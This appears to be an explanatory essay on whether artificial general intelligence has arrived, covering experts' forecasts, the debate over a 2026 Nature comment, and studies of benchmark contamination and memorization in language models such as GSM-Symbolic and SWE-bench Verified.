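Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering will deal with most of the gaps. The exception is continual learning, which they expect to need a breakthrough about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, but not as large as the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They quote one idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which is to update a model's weights while it works through a long input.

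Hassabis is a little less confident in existing methods. He told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, but he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component. He rejects AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

Marcus argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while a language model relies on one method, predicting sequences from a great deal of data. He would instead combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit facts and rules. He also doubts that generality is the right goal for now, and R&D World reports that he admires AlphaFold 3, which only predicts molecular structures. Even so, he sees some value in language models as preparation, and called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI at a December 2025 event, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for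 AGI* (2025).

The line between symbolic methods and language models is becoming harder to draw. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program libraries to help it solve them. Marcus called the model impressive and said it was vindicating to see it build and use symbolic models of the world, in a post that forum user gleem quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. But a language model wrote the programs, so people who favour present methods can also claim the success. According to a summary of his essay in iXBT's *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind counts continual learning and the formation of new concepts among the remaining limits, and researchers have not agreed on whether existing designs can overcome them.

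### How the forecasts moved

Hassabis has changed his forecast several times. The table converts his statements into calendar years.

| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| About May 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
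| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025) gives the first figure, and Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives the February one. Marcus quotes the January 2026 and May figures to point out how different they are, and sides with the more cautious January one. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports the October figure, which comes from an interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

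Hassabis's forecast shortened sharply during 2026, but the October dates are within the range he gave in January 2025. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that he admitted some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. His dates are therefore weak evidence of how many gaps have closed. In April he still listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved.

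Legg's forecast moved less. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that by late November he had raised the probability to 65% after a series of scientific results obtained with AI. He had expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. That is several years later than Hassabis's latest dates for a similarly demanding standard.

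In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Marcus, responding to Hassabis's May forecast, ruled out AGI this decade for the reasons Hassabis had given in January. His November post, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), is mostly about the finances of AI companies and gives no new date. He still faults the models for being unreliable and following instructions poorly, but concedes that they may be improving.

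### Are the standards fair?

A poor score need not mean that an AI system lacks a faculty, because people have gaps too. Marcus used a set of questions to argue that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could not model the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* reports that a five-year-old got 73% of the same questions right, while GPT-3 got 63%. Five-year-olds reason less well than adults, but they are not missing a part of the brain. GPT-3 is obsolete, but the same reasoning applies to any list of failures.

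Some items on the lists are also doubtful as requirements for intelligence. A person who is blind or cannot move is no less intelligent for it, which makes vision and physical skill look optional. Memory is a harder case because someone who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury would need help in most jobs, yet she may still reason well, and few people would call her unintelligent. Hassabis's demand for both original theories and original art would exclude nearly everyone, even Einstein. Hassabis answers that the human brain has produced all of these things, so his standard applies to what human minds can do collectively, and no individual has to meet it.

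Another complaint is that the lists change whenever systems improve. If critics can always add another item, no system can prove them wrong. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then, in a bet, turning to the ten requirements, some of which look more like superintelligence. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts around the launch of GPT-5, describes being sure that something was missing without knowing what. Memory was an obvious candidate, but ChatGPT already had a form of it.

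Mathematics offers an example. In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of the problems may have stayed unsolved through obscurity. Obscurity cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, stayed unsolved. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that volunteer mathematicians certified a proof that Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude. The critics can still argue that this proof recombines known techniques, but they would have to show that it does.

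Hassabis has been more consistent on this point. In January 2025 he was already asking for systems that invent hypotheses instead of just proving existing ones, so proving an old conjecture, however hard, does not meet his requirement. Newer work may come closer. According to Inc. Russia, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity in late November that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still debating it, and even if it is right, the question will be how much of the central idea came from the model.

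Legg's test allows testers to keep adding tasks to the list, as long as most people can do them. If the testers search for months without finding a failure, the system passes.

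## The view that current AI is already general

Many people would fail a test like Legg's. Suppose the testers pick 100 everyday mental tasks, each of which 95% of adults can do. If these abilities were independent of each other, the share of adults who could do all 100 would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about one in 170. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but plenty of capable adults would still fail. Those who think AI is already general start from this observation. An ordinary adult has general intelligence without being able to do everything, so a machine should not have to do everything either.

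### The 2023 essay

In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that ChatGPT and its early rivals were already general. They admitted that these models invented citations and got simple sums wrong, but compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and far worse than later computers, but it was already general because it could follow instructions with loops and conditions, which earlier machines could not.

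The essay lists five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input and output (such as text and images), languages, and the ability to follow new instructions. The last most distinguishes them from narrow systems such as recommenders, whose engineers decide what task they perform. Anyone who can write a sentence can give a language model a new task. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, and the model can look for some, such as "give" and "take", without further training.

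Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that current AI systems are competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as both the task and the answer can be put into words and the result can be measured. Those conditions exclude physical work and much office work whose quality is hard to score.

Marcus (2023) replied about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that in the 1960s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. Failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust new ones, but they are weaker evidence against a claim about what existing systems can do.

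Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, according to Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks language is special because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. People are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still play chess.

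Under this definition, a system can be general while doing most things badly, so calling it general tells us little about what it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis could agree on exactly what a model can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, set a higher standard. The four researchers come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, and Nature published their comment in February. They require both breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which means doing well in those areas. Their argument has four steps:

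1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual masters every subject or is always right, so general intelligence requires only adequate breadth with some depth.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way.
4. Current models show at least as much breadth and depth as we accept in people.

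Some researchers conclude that current models have general intelligence, which they say does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, as in the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In March 2025, another team at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The middle level includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think that current models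 reach the first two levels and don't need to reach the third, because hardly any people do. People are also considered generally intelligent without winning olympiad medals.

They answer many objections by comparing the models with people or with imagined beings.

| What critics say models lack | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A body | Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely by text and synthesized speech, or an alien who speaks to us by radio |
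| Goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when someone asks |
| Reliable facts | People, who have false memories and biases |
| Learning from few examples | A chess master who took ten years to reach the level that another reached in one |

The comparison with false memories works well because it shows that critics who demand perfect accuracy ask more of machines than of people. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Will Conner proposes a different requirement, that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Requiring a machine to form goals is not a double standard, because practically every adult does so. Chen and colleagues answer that an Oracle, a system that gives accurate answers on request, would be intelligent without meeting Conner's requirement.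 That may be right, but it is a claim about what intelligence means, and a comparison with people does not support it because the Oracle is not like a person in this respect.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Industry leaders made bolder claims with less argument. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, when an AI might be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). He made the test easier by adding that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Later in the podcast, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

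This is a strange test of generality because most generally intelligent people would fail it, and a system might pass with one popular product and little ability at anything else. Huang also gave no example of an AI that had passed. Six months later, the technology analyst Gil Luria still called such a company hypothetical (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Huang may use "intelligence" in a more modest sense than his critics do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he describes intelligence as perceiving, understanding, reasoning and planning, and calls it a "commodity". He distinguishes it from humanity, which for him also includes character, compassion and determination.

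OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a news conference that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He went further in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying that for him personally, "I do think we're there".

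Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived". In the same post, reproduced in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 "coming online next". He said nothing about the billion-dollar company. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

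AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold in his September statement. Both also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. Marcus asked publicly whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Such an incentive doesn't make the claims false, but outsiders can't check them without knowing what would count as success, so they have to rely on the speakers' judgment. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did so well, declined to call the model AGI.

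Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint would count against superintelligence but hardly against generality, because a general system need not do more than a capable person can. The argument in Nature should be judged on its premises, so the weaknesses of Huang's and Brockman's statements don't count against it.

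### Exams made for people

Much of the evidence for depth comes from tests that are hard for people. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave the main reason to treat this evidence with caution. We assume that a person who passes a law exam can also do a range of related work, because people who pass usually can. But developers can train a model on the exam's question types, and the models that passed such exams in 2023 were not qualified to practise law.

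How much a pass should change our minds depends on how likely someone would be to pass without the ability:

odds after = odds before × P(pass, given the ability) ÷ P(pass, given no ability)

Suppose, for illustration, that people and models with real legal competence pass 90% of the time. If people without it pass only 2% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a person is competent by 45. But a model without it may have practised on thousands of similar questions. If such models pass half the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is competent by only 1.8.

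Chen and colleagues can reply that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates. If each pass multiplied the odds by 1.8, ten independent passes would multiply them by about 357. But the passes may not be independent. If a model does well because it was trained on exam questions of every kind, a tenth exam adds little to the first nine. Success on tasks that nobody could have prepared it for would be much better evidence, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also point out.

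A comment on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, gives an example of what exams can miss. Law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to models learning from written judgments, which often leave out reasons that were decisive for the judge.

The 73% result raises a similar problem. A machine can't be more human than a person, so a test on which it beats real people must partly measure something else, such as how well it fits the judges' idea of a person. Kahn notes that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman won a live Turing test competition in 2014 despite having hardly any other human abilities. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues put conversation at their lowest level. Their case depends much more on the middle level.

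### What behaviour leaves open

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to show intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, he imagines a huge table that lists a suitable reply to anything a person might type. Nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that when we credit a person with intelligence, we also rely on knowing that she has a human brain and isn't looking up the answers on a phone.

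Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion weights must therefore produce most of its replies in some other way. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible but thinks this doesn't matter, because he is only showing that a system could in principle behave intelligently without being intelligent. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

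In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. He argues that we have no rival explanation for human thought, but that a language model's known mechanism, statistical prediction of tokens, is enough to explain what it does. Before accepting that a system is AGI, he would want evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

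This asks for too much, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism, so no program could provide such evidence, even though Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. The argument also has the same flaw as the claim that models "just predict the next word": we cannot tell from a model's training goal what method it has learned. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who wrote the Nature comment, says that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

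Another objection is that models only interpolate, meaning that they fill gaps between examples in their training data and fail beyond them. A commenter at Leiter Reports replies that this distinction is hard to apply when data have many dimensions. Suppose that 99 examples each have one measured feature. A new example from the same source will fall between the smallest and largest earlier values 98% of the time. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the earlier range on every one is

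0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002.

Almost all new examples, including many easy ones, therefore lie outside the training examples in some respect, so whether a model "only interpolates" is a poor guide to what it can do.

Maudlin is right that mechanism matters, but evidence from inside a model, as in the Dallas example, can strengthen the case for intelligence as well as weaken it.

### How much is adequate?

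Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence has no exact boundary, but that we can recognize clear cases: people have it and pocket calculators don't. Many useful concepts are like this. But current models resemble both cases. They can discuss almost any subject, as people can, but like calculators, they do some things superbly and don't learn from earlier work.

The comment's definition also shifts. Chen and colleagues begin with the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but later dismiss the need for a body as human-centred bias. Another Daily Nous commenter, Daniel Story, replies that their starting definition was human-centred too, and that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant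 the same thing.

Parity with individuals is also hard to judge from the number of tasks failed. In the example of 100 tasks, the average adult fails five, but different adults fail different ones. If a model also fails five, every copy of it may fail the same five, and they may include something that nearly everyone can do, such as learning a job over several months. Because people have gaps, a general system can have some too, but that doesn't make every gap acceptable.

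The chess example in the comment raises another difficulty, because learning efficiency matters if a general system has to handle tasks it has not seen before. A player who took ten years to master chess is as good as one who took a year, but if both had to learn a new game by next month, most people would bet on the faster learner. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar point to Musser when he says that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. Defenders can answer that a model does that reading only once and can then pick up many new tasks from a short prompt.

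Even saying that a model "can do" a task requires a threshold, such as how much supervision is allowed. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

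## Testing for recall

Passing an exam is weak evidence of a model's ability if the questions and answers were in its training data. Developers rarely publish those data, so outsiders usually cannot check. Most tests for recall are therefore indirect. Researchers change a question, write a new one or choose one whose answer is hard to look up, and see whether the model gets it right.

### Searching the training data

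Developers can search their own data for test questions. They usually remove documents that share too many n-grams (runs of n words) with the test, a method that *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) mentions in passing. For example, a test might ask "Ana bakes 3 trays of 12 rolls twice a week. How many rolls does she bake in a whole year?" These 20 words form 13 overlapping runs of eight words. A web page that copies the question contains all 13, so the filter catches it. A page that changes "Ana" to "Omar", "twice" to "once" and "she" to "he" contains none of them, because every run includes at least one of the changed words. The filter would miss this page, even though a model could learn from it exactly how to solve the test question.

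Some developers also compare texts by meaning, which catches more rewordings. They then have to decide how much similarity counts as a match, since any good arithmetic textbook contains problems like Ana's. Finding a question in the training data also doesn't show that the model recalled the answer, because it may have been trained on the page once and retained nothing specific from it.

### What a gap in scores means

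Another approach is to compare a model's scores on published questions and on altered versions of them. Take an invented case in which a model gets 90% of 100 published questions right, but only 70% of versions with new names and numbers. Let r be the share of the originals that it recalls, and s its chance of solving a question that it does not recall. If recall never helps with the altered versions, then

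r + (1 − r)s = 0.9 and s = 0.7,

which gives r = 0.2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.67. On these assumptions, the model recalled two-thirds of the originals, much more than the 20-point gap might suggest, because it could have solved most of the recalled questions anyway. But it can also solve 70% of the questions without recalling them, so the same gap is evidence of both memory and ability.

The calculation assumes that the two versions are equally hard. If the new numbers are larger, the model may make more arithmetic mistakes, which could produce the gap without any recall. Researchers can check this by giving both versions to people, or to models trained before the originals came out. The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. With 100 of each kind, it is about 11 points on the gap, but with only 20 of each it would be about 24, so chance could explain the whole gap.

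These tests are good at detecting memorized answers, but a model with no gap at all may still be relying on stored methods.

### New arithmetic problems

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, carried out both checks to find out whether models had memorized GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, and kept 1,205 problems that matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Other people tried to spot one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models that could not have seen GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

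The worst models were 8% less accurate on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that memorization was part of the reason. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

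Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They infer that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. This is plausible, though only Mistral could confirm what was in the training data.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew a much harsher conclusion in *GSM-Symbolic*. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant detail. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the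 small kiwis and got 185.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the 25 models got right. The last two columns use altered questions too.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

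Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. This explanation fits the small models' results better than the large ones'. Changing the numbers barely affected GPT-4o's performance, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, still did well when conditions were added. Only the irrelevant details made every model perform much worse.

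Even the drops from new numbers are less certain than they look. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, only slightly less than Gemma's 8-point drop. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the study as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues later conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they do not share those assumptions.

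Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that accounts for the fact that 50 variants of one question are not independent. Only eight of the 20 models' scores changed by more than chance would readily explain. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had tried to keep the ranges close. Allowing for this removed the significant effect in half of those eight models. The retest weakens the case for memorization but does not refute it, because with only 100 original questions, a real but small drop could easily go undetected.

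### Irrelevant details in 2026

The strongest result in the Apple study was the drop in accuracy caused by irrelevant details. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of this test with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Opus wrote new details. The models' accuracy again fell sharply.

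However, many of the added details might reasonably have affected the answer. If a question gives this month's price and last month's sale price, it may not be clear which to use. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, therefore reviewed the details and judged only 117 of 945 irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for larger orders than the one in the question. On the questions with these details, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance.

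The rerun shows that newer models can ignore plainly irrelevant information. It explains the original drop less convincingly, because language models judged which details were relevant, and such a filter may remove exactly the details that mislead language models. Opus kept 36% of the details when it did the sorting, while the other judge kept 12%, so the two often disagreed, though the drop disappeared with either. Few people would say that a small kiwi might not count as a kiwi, so at least some of the 2024 errors were real. Asking people to sort the same details would help determine how many.

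### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also changed the rules of 11 kinds of task. In base 9, for example, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 47 is 73 rather than 72. A model that understands carrying should be able to adapt, while one that has memorized ordinary sums will get the wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly when it worked step by step.

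| Base | No examples | After 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did worst in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to ordinary base 10 arithmetic than base 8 or 16 is. Programmers often use base 8 and base 16, so these appear more often in training text, and that seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10. To check that the model had understood the instructions, the researchers also asked it for the number after a given one. It was right 90% of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its errors.

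Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 was right 88% of the time about whether a sequence of opening chess moves was legal, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped places, where guessing would give 50%. It correctly predicted the output of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when the researchers specified a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. In logic problems, false premises reduced its accuracy less, from 99% to 83%.

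Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are matters of degree, and that the models did some of both. The base 9 results support this. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 88% after it saw 16 examples, which could hardly have happened if it knew only ordinary sums. It must have had much of the general procedure but often failed to use it without examples. The researchers put more weight on the remaining gap.

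The study didn't test people on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to the new rules with enough time, but that most would also make mistakes in base 9 at first. The models date from early 2023, before reasoning models, so their scores are out of date. In later tests with ARC puzzles, the player also had to work out the rules.

### Apple's puzzles and the reply

Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), started a bigger argument. It compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on puzzles that the researchers could make longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023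 for ten.

The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both types eventually solved none as the puzzles grew. The researchers took this as a fundamental limitation that reasoning only postpones.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days. According to its acknowledgements, Claude Opus did most of the writing. The paper objected that models had run into limits on how much they could write, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution is not necessarily difficult. For example, the same short procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs.

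A sudden collapse can also happen to a solver that knows the procedure perfectly. If it makes one slip in every 1,000 moves and a slip ruins the attempt, its chance of finishing is

0.999³¹ ≈ 0.97 for five discs, 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36 for ten, and 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.02 for twelve.

Failing at twelve discs is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the method, though it shows that the model can't reliably carry it out without help. An agent could instead write a short program to make the moves.

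But length can't explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, nearly always solved the five-disc tower but failed at a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that the web has few examples of river crossings of that size. This fits the view that models do better on problems that are more common in their training text, at least for this model. But one comparison of two different puzzles can't show whether the model failed because the puzzle was rare or because it was hard in some other way.

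### Questions newer than the model

The simplest protection against contamination is to use questions that did not exist when training ended. Mathematical olympiads provide new ones every year, along with the scores of strong human contestants. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reasoning models on the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest. Human experts graded the proofs. The models tested first scored below 5% on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added later, scored about 25%. These models had done far better in contests where only the final number counts, which suggests that they could often find an answer without being able to justify it.

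Four months later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both systems solved five of the six problems. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's, so Google's score has better independent support. Neither system was publicly available at the time, so outsiders could not repeat the runs.

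These contests rule out memorized answers much more convincingly than GSM8k does. A system could still rely on memorized methods, since the new problems call for many of the same techniques as old ones, which contestants also train on. The contests also give little evidence of how a system would do on a problem that might have no solution, because olympiad problems always have one that can be worked out in a few hours. Open research problems are a harder test in that respect.

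### Questions that a web search does not answer

A language model that is only a better search engine should do badly on questions that people can't answer by searching. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains such questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists who had or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with full access to the web.

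Guessing alone would give 25%. If the non-specialists either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 34% means that they knew only 12% of the answers, because

0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34.

So half an hour with a search engine was of very little use to them.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 of these questions. It includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, now reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The best models make so few mistakes that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them.

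The 65% that Artificial Analysis also gives for specialists comes from the full set of 448 questions. The Diamond questions are, by design, ones that both specialist checkers got right, so the 31-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's score and the 65% does not measure its lead over specialists on those questions.

GPQA is good evidence against the simplest version of the search view. Intelligent non-specialists could find relevant pages, but they also needed to understand the subject and combine several facts. But a model's training has in effect covered the textbooks that these people had not read, so some of its advantage could come from having much more knowledge available at once. The questions have also been public since 2023, so answers that were Google-proof then may now be in a training set. GPT-4's score of 39% is less likely to be inflated by this than a 2026 model's 96%, but it is also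 much less impressive.

### When a coding benchmark leaks

Programming seemed to offer a more realistic test. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping 500. For about a year and a half, AI developers routinely reported their models' scores on it.

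OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described.

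Some tests were too strict. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features the description did not ask for. In total, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, even if every task outside the audit was sound.

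This also gave OpenAI a way to detect contamination. A model that solves a nearly impossible task may be using information that was not in the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only". A model can sometimes guess the right name from the rest of the code, but GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software, and roughly which version had introduced it.

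OpenAI then searched for leaks more systematically. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 had the correct fix, so another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Opus reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced details of a fix when given little more than the task's identification number.

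This can hardly be called reasoning, and it is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. We don't know what they would have scored otherwise, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points came from memory, and most descriptions contain enough information to solve the task without having seen it before. OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks its competitors use, but its examples are specific enough for others to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own tests.

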